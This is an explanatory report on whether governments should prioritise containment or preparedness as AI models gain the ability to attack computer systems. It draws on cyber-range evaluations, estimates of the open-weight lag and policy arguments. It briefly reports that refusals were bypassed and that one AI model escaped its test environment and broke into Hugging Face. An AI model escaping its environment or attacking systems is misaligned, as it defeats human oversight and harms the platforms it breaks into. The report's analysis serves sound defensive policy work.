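# Preparedness versus Containment as Responses to Spreading AI Cyber-Attack Capabilities

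## What preparedness and containment mean

Preparedness and containment are two responses to the spread of AI models that can break into computer systems. Containment means trying to keep that ability away from people who would misuse it, for example by withholding a powerful model from the public or restricting exports of the chips that run such models. Preparedness starts from the assumption that attackers will get the ability sooner or later, and involves warning likely victims, hardening their systems and planning how they will recover. A country can do both at once, and the debate is mostly about which should come first.

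The question became pressing in 2026. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out a multi-step attack by itself. Anthropic released it only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Other models with similar abilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, soon followed, as the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) noted in a 2026 bulletin on the robustness of financial infrastructure.

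### An ordinary intrusion

Attacks on software long predate Mythos, and a case from 2025 illustrates most of the terms needed here. Technicians use a program called SimpleHelp to control other people's computers remotely. Versions up to 5.5.7 had several vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an outsider can use to get into a system or take control of it. One of them allowed "path traversal", in which an outsider reaches files on the machine outside the folder that a program is meant to share. The maker released a patch, an update that removes the flaw, but not everyone installed it.

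From January 2025, ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand money to unlock them, broke into organisations that still ran the old version. Some victims were customers of a company that supplies billing software to utilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) reported "service disruptions and double extortion incidents" and thought the attackers had probably got in through the path traversal flaw. In double extortion, the criminals also copy the files and threaten to publish them.

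According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), attackers usually look for targets and weaknesses, develop and deploy a means of attack, then keep their access long enough to steal data or destroy systems. The means of attack is often an exploit, a working method of using a particular vulnerability. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares exploits to crowbars. A person can take days or weeks to write a sophisticated exploit, but researchers have used AI models older than Mythos to write one in hours.

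The SimpleHelp victims could have fixed the vulnerability by updating. That isn't possible with a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no patch when attackers first use it or others first learn of it. Zero-days used to be scarce and expensive. Aybars Tuncdogan writes in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), a guest commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, that a zero-day exploit for a web browser can cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. Tuncdogan also cites research by the American think tank RAND, which found that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery.

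A patch protects only the machines on which someone installs it, and publishing it shows attackers where to look. IAPS points out that hospitals and utilities often cannot take equipment offline for an update, so many systems stay unpatched for months or years. Some are legacy systems that can no longer be properly patched. The average time from the disclosure of a vulnerability to its confirmed exploitation has fallen from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. Those averages cover only flaws with known exploits, so they exaggerate the danger from a typical flaw, but defenders still have very little time to patch the dangerous ones.

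Britain's National Health Service had more time than that in 2017. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the service's technology agency had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch their systems, but that the Department of Health had not known whether local NHS bodies were prepared for a cyber attack. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware hit 81 of 236 NHS trusts in England and infected 603 other health organisations, leading to about 19,000 cancelled appointments, according to *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts*, an article from HFMA, an association of health finance managers.

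### The same skill on both sides

A team protecting a network does much of what an attacker does. It searches the software for flaws, checks whether each one is exploitable, and sometimes pays outsiders to attempt a full break-in (penetration testing). Unlike an attacker, the team has permission to do this and fixes the flaws it finds. Mythos reportedly helped to find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to the RUSI commentary, though nobody disclosed how severe they were. The same list could help Firefox's developers repair the browser or help a criminal start planning an attack.

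Both attackers and defenders came to use earlier hacking tools. Metasploit, sqlmap and Burp Suite, for example, made parts of hacking easy in the 2000s and caused some alarm, but serious defenders then adopted them for their own testing. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe a similar history in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026). They discuss automated flaw-finders such as fuzzers, which feed software malformed input until something breaks. These tools have outdone humans for years and anyone can download them, but defenders could use them better because they had deeper access to the systems under test. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the internet's early years were rougher, and that for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

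Whether AI will follow that pattern depends on more than who finds a flaw first. A defender has to write the patch, test it and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders in critical sectors, unlike attackers, need tools of assured reliability, and no standard tests for this exist. The security researcher Joshua Saxe is more hopeful. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can vet their software before releasing it. Specialists call the relative advantage of the two sides the offence-defence balance, and it is still uncertain which way AI will shift it.

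Containment is difficult because requests from attackers and defenders may look alike. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for exploits also turns away the hospital technician who needs to know whether a flaw is dangerous.

### Where each response acts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to the damage it causes into five steps. First, someone develops the capability. It then diffuses, meaning that various users can get it. Next, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, the attempt succeeds (the "initial harm"), and wider damage follows (the "impact"). Measures that act on development or diffusion change the capability or access to it. Adaptation reduces the expected damage while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse".

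Containment and preparedness differ in much the same way. Containment is meant to change who has the capability, and preparedness is meant to change what happens when somebody uses it. The paper compares its own distinction to the one in climate policy between mitigation, which cuts emissions, and adaptation, which deals with the warming that occurs anyway.

Adaptive measures come in three kinds, depending on whether they help society avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. The paper's running example is spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient:

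| Step | In the example | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write such emails | Train the model to resist harmful requests |
| Diffusion | A criminal gets access to the model | Release it in stages; cut off customers who break the rules |
| Use | The criminal has it write to a company's staff | **Avoid:** make staff names and contact details hard to obtain |
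| Initial harm | An employee falls for a message and the criminal reaches confidential files | **Defend:** train staff, flag suspect messages, let very few people open the most sensitive files |
| Impact | The criminal sells an arms maker's files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon | **Remedy:** keep some false documents among the real ones |

Punishment counts as avoidance, although it comes after the crime, because the threat of it influences the criminal's decision beforehand. Remedies take effect after the harm, but somebody usually has to arrange them earlier. CISA's *Ransomware Actors Exploit Unpatched SimpleHelp Remote Monitoring and Management* (2025) tells organisations with encrypted files to disconnect the machine, wipe it, reinstall the operating system and restore the data from a clean backup. This only works if they already have a clean backup. For attacks on critical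 infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid.

A few measures combine containment and preparedness. Offering a model only to selected defenders is a form of containment because it limits who has the capability, but its purpose may be to help people prepare. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt. According to the World Economic Forum's *Anthropic’s Mythos moment* (2026), Anthropic limited access to Mythos so that a small group could secure critical systems before such capabilities spread.

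Security engineers also use "containment" to mean confining an intruder to one part of a network. The World Economic Forum (2026) uses the word this way when it recommends "containment-focused architecture" to companies that plan for breaches. Isolation, a clearer word for this, is part of preparedness because it limits the damage from an attack already under way.

Preparation should produce resilience, the ability of an organisation or a society to keep essential functions going during an attack and to recover afterwards. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience more broadly, as the capacity to adapt. Bengio and colleagues also include resistance to the initial shock. Their definition covers a second login check, as well as dividing a network so that operators can cut off an infected part while backup systems keep running.

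The idea comes from earlier work in cybersecurity. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes how defenders gradually gave up hope of keeping every intruder out. In the 1990s they relied on firewalls around a trusted internal network, which left the inside poorly protected once someone got through. They then turned to monitoring and incident response, later tried to anticipate attackers, and now design systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. The reason Li and Zhu give is that "absolute security is neither achievable nor economically sustainable". Bengio and colleagues rate procedures for responding to cyber incidents as relatively mature, but found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work in an AI context.

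### What the disagreement is about

Few people in this debate reject either approach outright. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner opposes nonproliferation, the strongest form of containment, which is a sustained policy of preventing a capability's spread, modeled on nuclear arms control. But Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) supports limited efforts to delay the spread, because delay lengthens the "adaptation buffer", the time society has to prepare for a danger it can foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan put resilience first but allow that restricting access might help in the short run. Saxe comes closest to outright rejection, writing that "Restriction is a losing battle" and urging American companies to publish stronger models for anyone to download. But Saxe also wants companies to monitor the models they keep on their own servers and to block abusers.

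People who favour barriers make similar allowances. IAPS recommends that the US government both maintain export controls on chips and fund the repair of vulnerabilities. Toner reports that when she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two.

The remaining dispute is over which approach should take priority and how long containment should last. Money, official attention and legislatures' willingness to impose requirements are all limited. A government can direct legal requirements at a small number of AI developers or at the far larger number of hospitals, water utilities and software suppliers whose systems need work. Duration matters just as much. A delay of a few months may require only one company's restraint, but Kapoor and Narayanan think an indefinite barrier would require licences for new models and restrictions on open-weight models, whose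 trained parameters anyone can download and run.

People arguing over whether to prioritize preparedness or containment tend to conflate three questions: whether a barrier can work, whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and whether it leads people to prepare less.

Whether a barrier works depends on how long it must last and whom it must stop. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. If they are right, a barrier meant to last indefinitely will fail, but one meant to give browser developers a short head start may succeed. Similarly, a model's refusal to help may stop an amateur even if a spy agency can get around it.

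A barrier that works may still do more harm than good. Defenders lose a tool, and if the state enforces the barrier, citizens may lose some freedom to publish and do research. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The precedent is weaker for AI that writes exploits, since encryption mainly protects people. A barrier that only partly works may also be worth keeping if it does little harm.

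Whether containment displaces preparedness depends on how institutions behave. Kapoor and Narayanan think barriers tempt governments because the executive can impose them alone on a few companies, whereas resilience takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. In their view, a government that relied on barriers alone would be exposed to a single advance that made capable models cheap to train, and "the damage will be that much greater when the dam eventually breaks". Toner's case for short delays assumes instead that defenders will use the time. The NHS is a discouraging example for both views. According to the National Audit Office, officials wrote to trusts in 2014 that they needed robust plans to move off old software such as Windows XP by April 2015. The trusts had no barrier to make them complacent and had years to act, but WannaCry still infected unpatched machines.

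## How attack capability spreads beyond the leading models

When one company's AI model gains a new ability to attack computer systems, other people can get a similar ability in several ways. Another developer may train an equally capable model and may publish it for anyone to download. Someone may copy the original model's skills, steal the model, or buy access from one of its customers. A barrier that slows the spread by one of these routes may have no effect on the others.

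Much of the evidence on how quickly attack capability spreads comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023.

### What the leading models can do

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) each.

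Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got about halfway through The Last Ones in early 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report, describes how a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished it in six of ten. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range with an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten runs.

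The Last Ones is a weakly defended network where no one responds to attacks and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published in December, reports results from the hardest so far.

The Zero Energy range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders separated the research computers from the corporate ones, protected the traffic between machines and installed software that detects attacks. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberate way in. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the models had to take administrative control of the research computers and received no instructions beyond that goal.

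OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's cyber range, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 worth of model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

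These results don't show that either model could break into a well-run company. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users. The range had automated protection but no security staff, so nobody responded to the intrusion. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, which made the start easier than AISI had intended. Zorz also notes that AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation, that the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and that the network had no cloud services or real users.

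The lack of defenders probably matters most, because a security team would have time to notice a 15-hour intrusion. Other simplifications may have made the test harder than real life. For example, Zero Energy had no legacy systems, but many hospitals and utilities do. AISI also thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human helper could improve the models' results.

### Rival developers and falling costs

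A rival can match a leading model without having access to it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and performed about as well in AISI's tests. According to gentic.news, it solved 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview and 52.4 per cent for OpenAI's own GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in two or three of ten runs (published accounts differ).

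AISI attributes hacking ability to general improvements in AI. A company that makes its model better at programming and long tasks is likely to make it better at attacks too, even unintentionally. This limits what one company can achieve by holding back a model. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, but it had no control over GPT-5.5. A government could slow rivals by restricting the chips they train on or by requiring licences, but this would also slow their progress in medicine and ordinary software.

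The cost of a given level of performance is also falling, so more people can afford it and criminals can target more victims. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released four months later, cost $6.12. The gap was much larger between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. AISI used advertised prices, so actual costs may differ. However, V4-Pro got less far through The Last Ones, a test of long attacks, than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking.

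Cheap models can still do work that is usually expensive, such as writing browser exploits. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Jaeho Lee of the research group Epoch AI reports testing GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. These exploits would be worth much less than a browser zero-day because each one stops working when the user updates, but far more people can afford them.

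No obvious barrier would stop prices from falling. Export controls can make computing power scarcer in some countries, but more efficient models need less of it.

### Open-weight releases

The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own servers, so the developer can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these options permanently. Anyone with a copy can run the model in private, pass it on, and often undo the training that made it refuse harmful requests.

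Safeguards in recent open-weight models have been weak even without such changes. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI easily bypassed the refusals.

Open weights have benefits, including some for defenders. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential data to an AI company, and researchers can study how the model works. Efforts to stop attack capability from spreading through open weights have to come before publication, when the developer can still delay the release or weaken the model. Two Chinese companies tried versions of these measures in 2026.

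In August, Z.ai began by giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Any head start the partners got lasted about two months at most.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It released the weights on 4 November.

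AISI then tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 model to which Anthropic restricts access. On a range called Doing Life, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to mean much. Neither model finished another range, Zero Energy, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

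Moonshot's changes may have made the model less dangerous, but writing exploits is only one part of an intrusion, and the published model could still carry out whole attacks. At the start of April 2026, no model had completed an attack on even AISI's weakly defended company network. Seven months later, anyone could download a model that sometimes broke into a better-defended one.

### Distillation, theft and resale

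In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many requests and trains a new model on the answers. The new model picks up some of the stronger one's skills at a fraction of the original research cost. The developer needs access to the stronger model, so that model's owner can slow distillation by verifying customers' identities, limiting their usage and looking for accounts with unusual request patterns. Refusing to write exploits keeps them out of the training examples, but answers to ordinary programming questions can still make the new model a better programmer, and programming skill carries over to hacking.

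A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gets all of its capabilities at once, without the owner's monitoring. The main barrier is good security at the AI company, which has to stop every attempt because one successful theft is as irreversible as an open-weight release. The damage might spread less widely than after a release, however, because a spy agency that stole a frontier model would have reason to keep it secret, and any thief would need powerful hardware to run it. AI companies also have to protect themselves from AI attackers. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which an AI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

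Resale is easier to reverse because the buyers never hold the model itself. A customer with a legitimate account sells access to people the AI company would have turned away, or a criminal steals an account and sells it. The buyers' requests still pass through the company's servers and safeguards, and the company can close the account once it notices. Identity checks and monitoring can therefore slow resale considerably, but they work less well if the reseller mixes many buyers' requests together. The risk is greatest for restricted models, whose approved users may have permission to do things that the public version blocks.

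### Agentic attack frameworks

A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a network, it needs software that passes its commands to tools, returns the results and records what it has already tried. Agentic attack frameworks such as ARTEX do this for intrusions, so the model can go from one step to the next without a person directing it. Security professionals wrote many of these frameworks for authorised testing, and anyone can download the free ones.

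A model can be much more dangerous with good supporting software than without it. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence services, argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and that evaluators should assess a model together with its tools and its freedom to act. The firm has a commercial interest in the threat, but AISI also expected better supporting software to improve its Zero Energy results. An open-weight model can therefore become more capable after its release, without any change to its weights, if somebody publishes a better framework for using it.

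In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios.

Containing the frameworks themselves looks nearly impossible, because they are ordinary programs, small enough to copy in moments, and legitimate testers need them. When an attacker connects a framework to a closed model, the model's owner can detect the activity and cut off the account, but no company can do that if the attacker uses an open-weight model on a private machine.

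### How far behind open-weight models are

The important number for planning a defence is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. To calculate it, researchers test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did equally well and count the time between them. The result depends on which tests they use, which closed models they include and when they stop counting.

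AISI published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to technically minded beginners to those for experts with more than ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

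AISI trusts the result from the ranges less, because it has fewer ranges than tasks. When a model gets stuck partway through a range, it is also unclear whether the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't stay on track through a long piece of work.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Its index combines the results of several hacking tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

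Epoch AI's lag looks longer than AISI's mainly because the two count differently. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch AI counted back from October, even though Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August. Counting to August would give a lag of four or five months, well inside AISI's range.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives two measures of how far open-weight models lag in general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best publicly available closed model when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and no better open-weight model had replaced it. The lag at release is better for predicting when the next capability will become freely available, while the lag on a given day shows how old the best freely available capability is.

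| Estimate | What it compares | How it counts | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Hacking ability | Between release dates | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Between release dates | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | Back from October | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on new ranges | From June to the release of Kimi's weights | 4 to 5 months |
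| Epoch AI, 2026 | General ability | Average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Back from 3 December | 93 days |

The choice of test can matter even more than the method of counting. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind both on ExploitBench, which requires a model to develop exploits. Anyone who relied on CyberGym alone would conclude that the lag had vanished.

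A large gap in scores may also close quickly. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, partly on ExploitBench (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Within a few months, Kimi K3's successor matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges.

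These published lags probably understate the time between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its free release, because none of them measures the gap to the most capable model in existence. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which was not Anthropic's best model by December. Outsiders can use the extra time only if the company tells them about the capability.

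In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests they can, and AISI now says the gap has "broadly held". OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If the gap continues to hold, an open-weight model should match it between March and June 2027. A return to the ten-month lag of 2025 would delay that to September. The date could also slip if Chinese developers kept their strongest models closed.

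## The argument for preparing first

If anyone can download a dangerous capability months after it first appears, a barrier can delay its spread by little more than those months. Several writers therefore conclude that governments should put most of their effort into preparation. Helen Toner made the fullest case for this in 2025, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had called for a lasting regime to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other malicious users.

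### Toner's argument

Toner agrees with advocates of nonproliferation about the danger and disagrees about the remedy. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. AI will make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or build biological weapons. Some people will try, and society can't yet reliably stop them.
2. A policy can aim at either of two targets. A frontier target is whatever model is the most capable at the time. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid.
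3. Training the best model costs more and more, but the cost of matching a level that somebody has already reached falls quickly.
4. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem. A person attacking a power grid needs a model that is good enough for the job, whether or not better ones exist.
5. To keep a fixed capability scarce, a government must therefore watch a growing number of developers, computers and transactions. Its controls become more invasive and less effective at the same time.
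6. Indefinite nonproliferation is therefore the wrong goal. Giving it up does nothing about the danger, however, so society needs another plan.
7. Between learning that a capability is coming and seeing it become widely available, there is some time. Toner calls this the adaptation buffer and wants society to spend it on defences.

To illustrate the problem, Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology hasn't developed that way, which is one reason nuclear controls have been workable.

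AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that nuclear controls work like an export cartel, which needs something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them into China and better algorithms reduce the need for them. The article also points out that even the oldest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. That difference helps the case for preparation, because an old AI model, unlike an old bomb, becomes less dangerous once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find.

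The claim about falling costs has held up well. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of more efficient training. Under the "access effect", a developer with a modest budget can eventually train a model with a capability that once required a huge budget. Under the "performance effect", the biggest spender uses the same efficiency gains to move further ahead, so it usually has a better model by the time a capability spreads.

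Some people have told Toner that this lead makes the frontier the right target after all, since defenders could use the newest model against attackers with older ones. She thinks this will work in some cases and treats it as one use of the buffer. It can't be enough on its own, because a better model may find a flaw in hospital equipment that no one can take offline to repair.

Toner was too optimistic about timing. She wrote that a task requiring a world-class computing cluster could often run on a gaming chip "a couple of years" later. Barry put the open-weight lag for hacking at six to seven months. The two measures differ somewhat, because a downloadable model may still need a powerful server, but attackers can rent one. In September 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had already arrived,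 about five months after its announcement (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Such fast diffusion makes indefinite control look even less realistic, but it leaves less time to adapt.

Officials seem to have reached a similar view. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action on AI threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the call as an acceptance that governments can no longer limit these capabilities to benign users.

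### Lengthening the buffer

Toner sees two worthwhile ways to lengthen the buffer. One is the limited delay that already occurs when companies keep new frontier models private and open equivalents lag behind. The other is learning earlier that a capability is coming.

Earlier warning would give defenders more time without restricting anyone, and some evidence suggests this is possible. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, security researchers predicted in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent in a year. Leading models reached around 80 per cent in early 2026, and Mythos scored 93 per cent.

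But a hospital administrator couldn't have done much with that forecast. A programming score doesn't show when a model will be able to break into a particular kind of network, and even specialists misjudge this, as AISI did with its hardest cyber range. And a forecast lengthens the buffer only if people act on it before the capability arrives.

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no warning. Infrastructure providers might find it extremely hard to overhaul their security. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil. In that case, she writes, "I don’t particularly like our chances." She argues that using the buffer well is a better bet than restricting access, but she doesn't promise that it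 will prevent a catastrophe.

The argument also does not cover loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human interests. Societies have long adapted to dangerous tools in human hands, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than people. Toner thinks controls on the largest computing clusters may make sense for that problem, since it concerns the most advanced AI systems.

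In cybersecurity, the risks of misuse and of runaway AI systems overlap. Booz Allen notes that the AI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted independently rather than on a criminal's orders. Better defences at Hugging Face would have helped regardless of who or what was attacking, so preparing for misuse also gives some protection against runaway systems. It would be unwise to rely on that protection against a system much more capable than its opponents.

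### Extraordinary intervention

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan share Toner's doubts about whether nonproliferation can work, but they are more concerned with what a government would have to do to enforce it. Their essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest three features that make an intervention extraordinary:

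- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that hasn't yet happened.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that others misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for an intervention the more of these features it has. They have little objection to voluntary tests before a model's release, which could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard export controls on chips as modest. Licensing every capable model and restricting open weights would be a much larger step. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for each release or restrict where AI researchers can travel.

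Advocates of preparing first worry that each failed barrier will create pressure for a stricter one. Nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, but governments didn't have to rebuild the system every few years. New digital technologies with both good and bad uses, by contrast, keep appearing. If governments treat each one as an emergency, they will gain a permanent say over what people can build and publish.

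Events soon gave this worry some support. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes this arrangement as voluntary. Ten days later the White House placed export controls on Mythos and its public version, Fable 5, after a report that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models because it couldn't easily comply. The government moved from a voluntary request to a severe restriction in under two weeks, though one episode doesn't establish a trend.

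The three criteria don't favour preparedness as clearly as Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. A law requiring hospitals to replace insecure equipment would also be precautionary, and it would burden hospitals, which aren't responsible for the attacks. Only the third criterion, bypassing normal lawmaking, clearly separates such a law from an emergency restriction on AI companies. If a legislature passed a narrow restriction on AI models after open debate, much of Kapoor and Narayanan's democratic objection would no longer apply, though they would still doubt that the restriction could work for long.

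Advocates of preparing first also argue from history. The early internet let malicious software spread by itself, causing billions of dollars in damage. Society responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and bounties for people who reported flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. Defenders similarly adopted automated flaw-finders for their own testing.

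However, those flaw-finders left much of an attacker's work undone. A fuzzer can show that a program crashes on certain input, but turning the crash into an exploit used to require a skilled person. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 did this work itself. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and combined several flaws to get around Firefox's remaining protections. The model's fastest attempt took 12 hours.

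The same experiment gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan. Each Firefox exploit cost $1,000, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox once they included preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. They spent about as much on Chrome and failed to break in, so good engineering still made a difference, at least against that model.

Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a rough transition. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and they concede that government action to improve security might have reduced the harm in the internet's early years. The history they describe therefore gives much more reason to spend money on protecting these organisations now than to expect them to adapt without help.

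### Money and power

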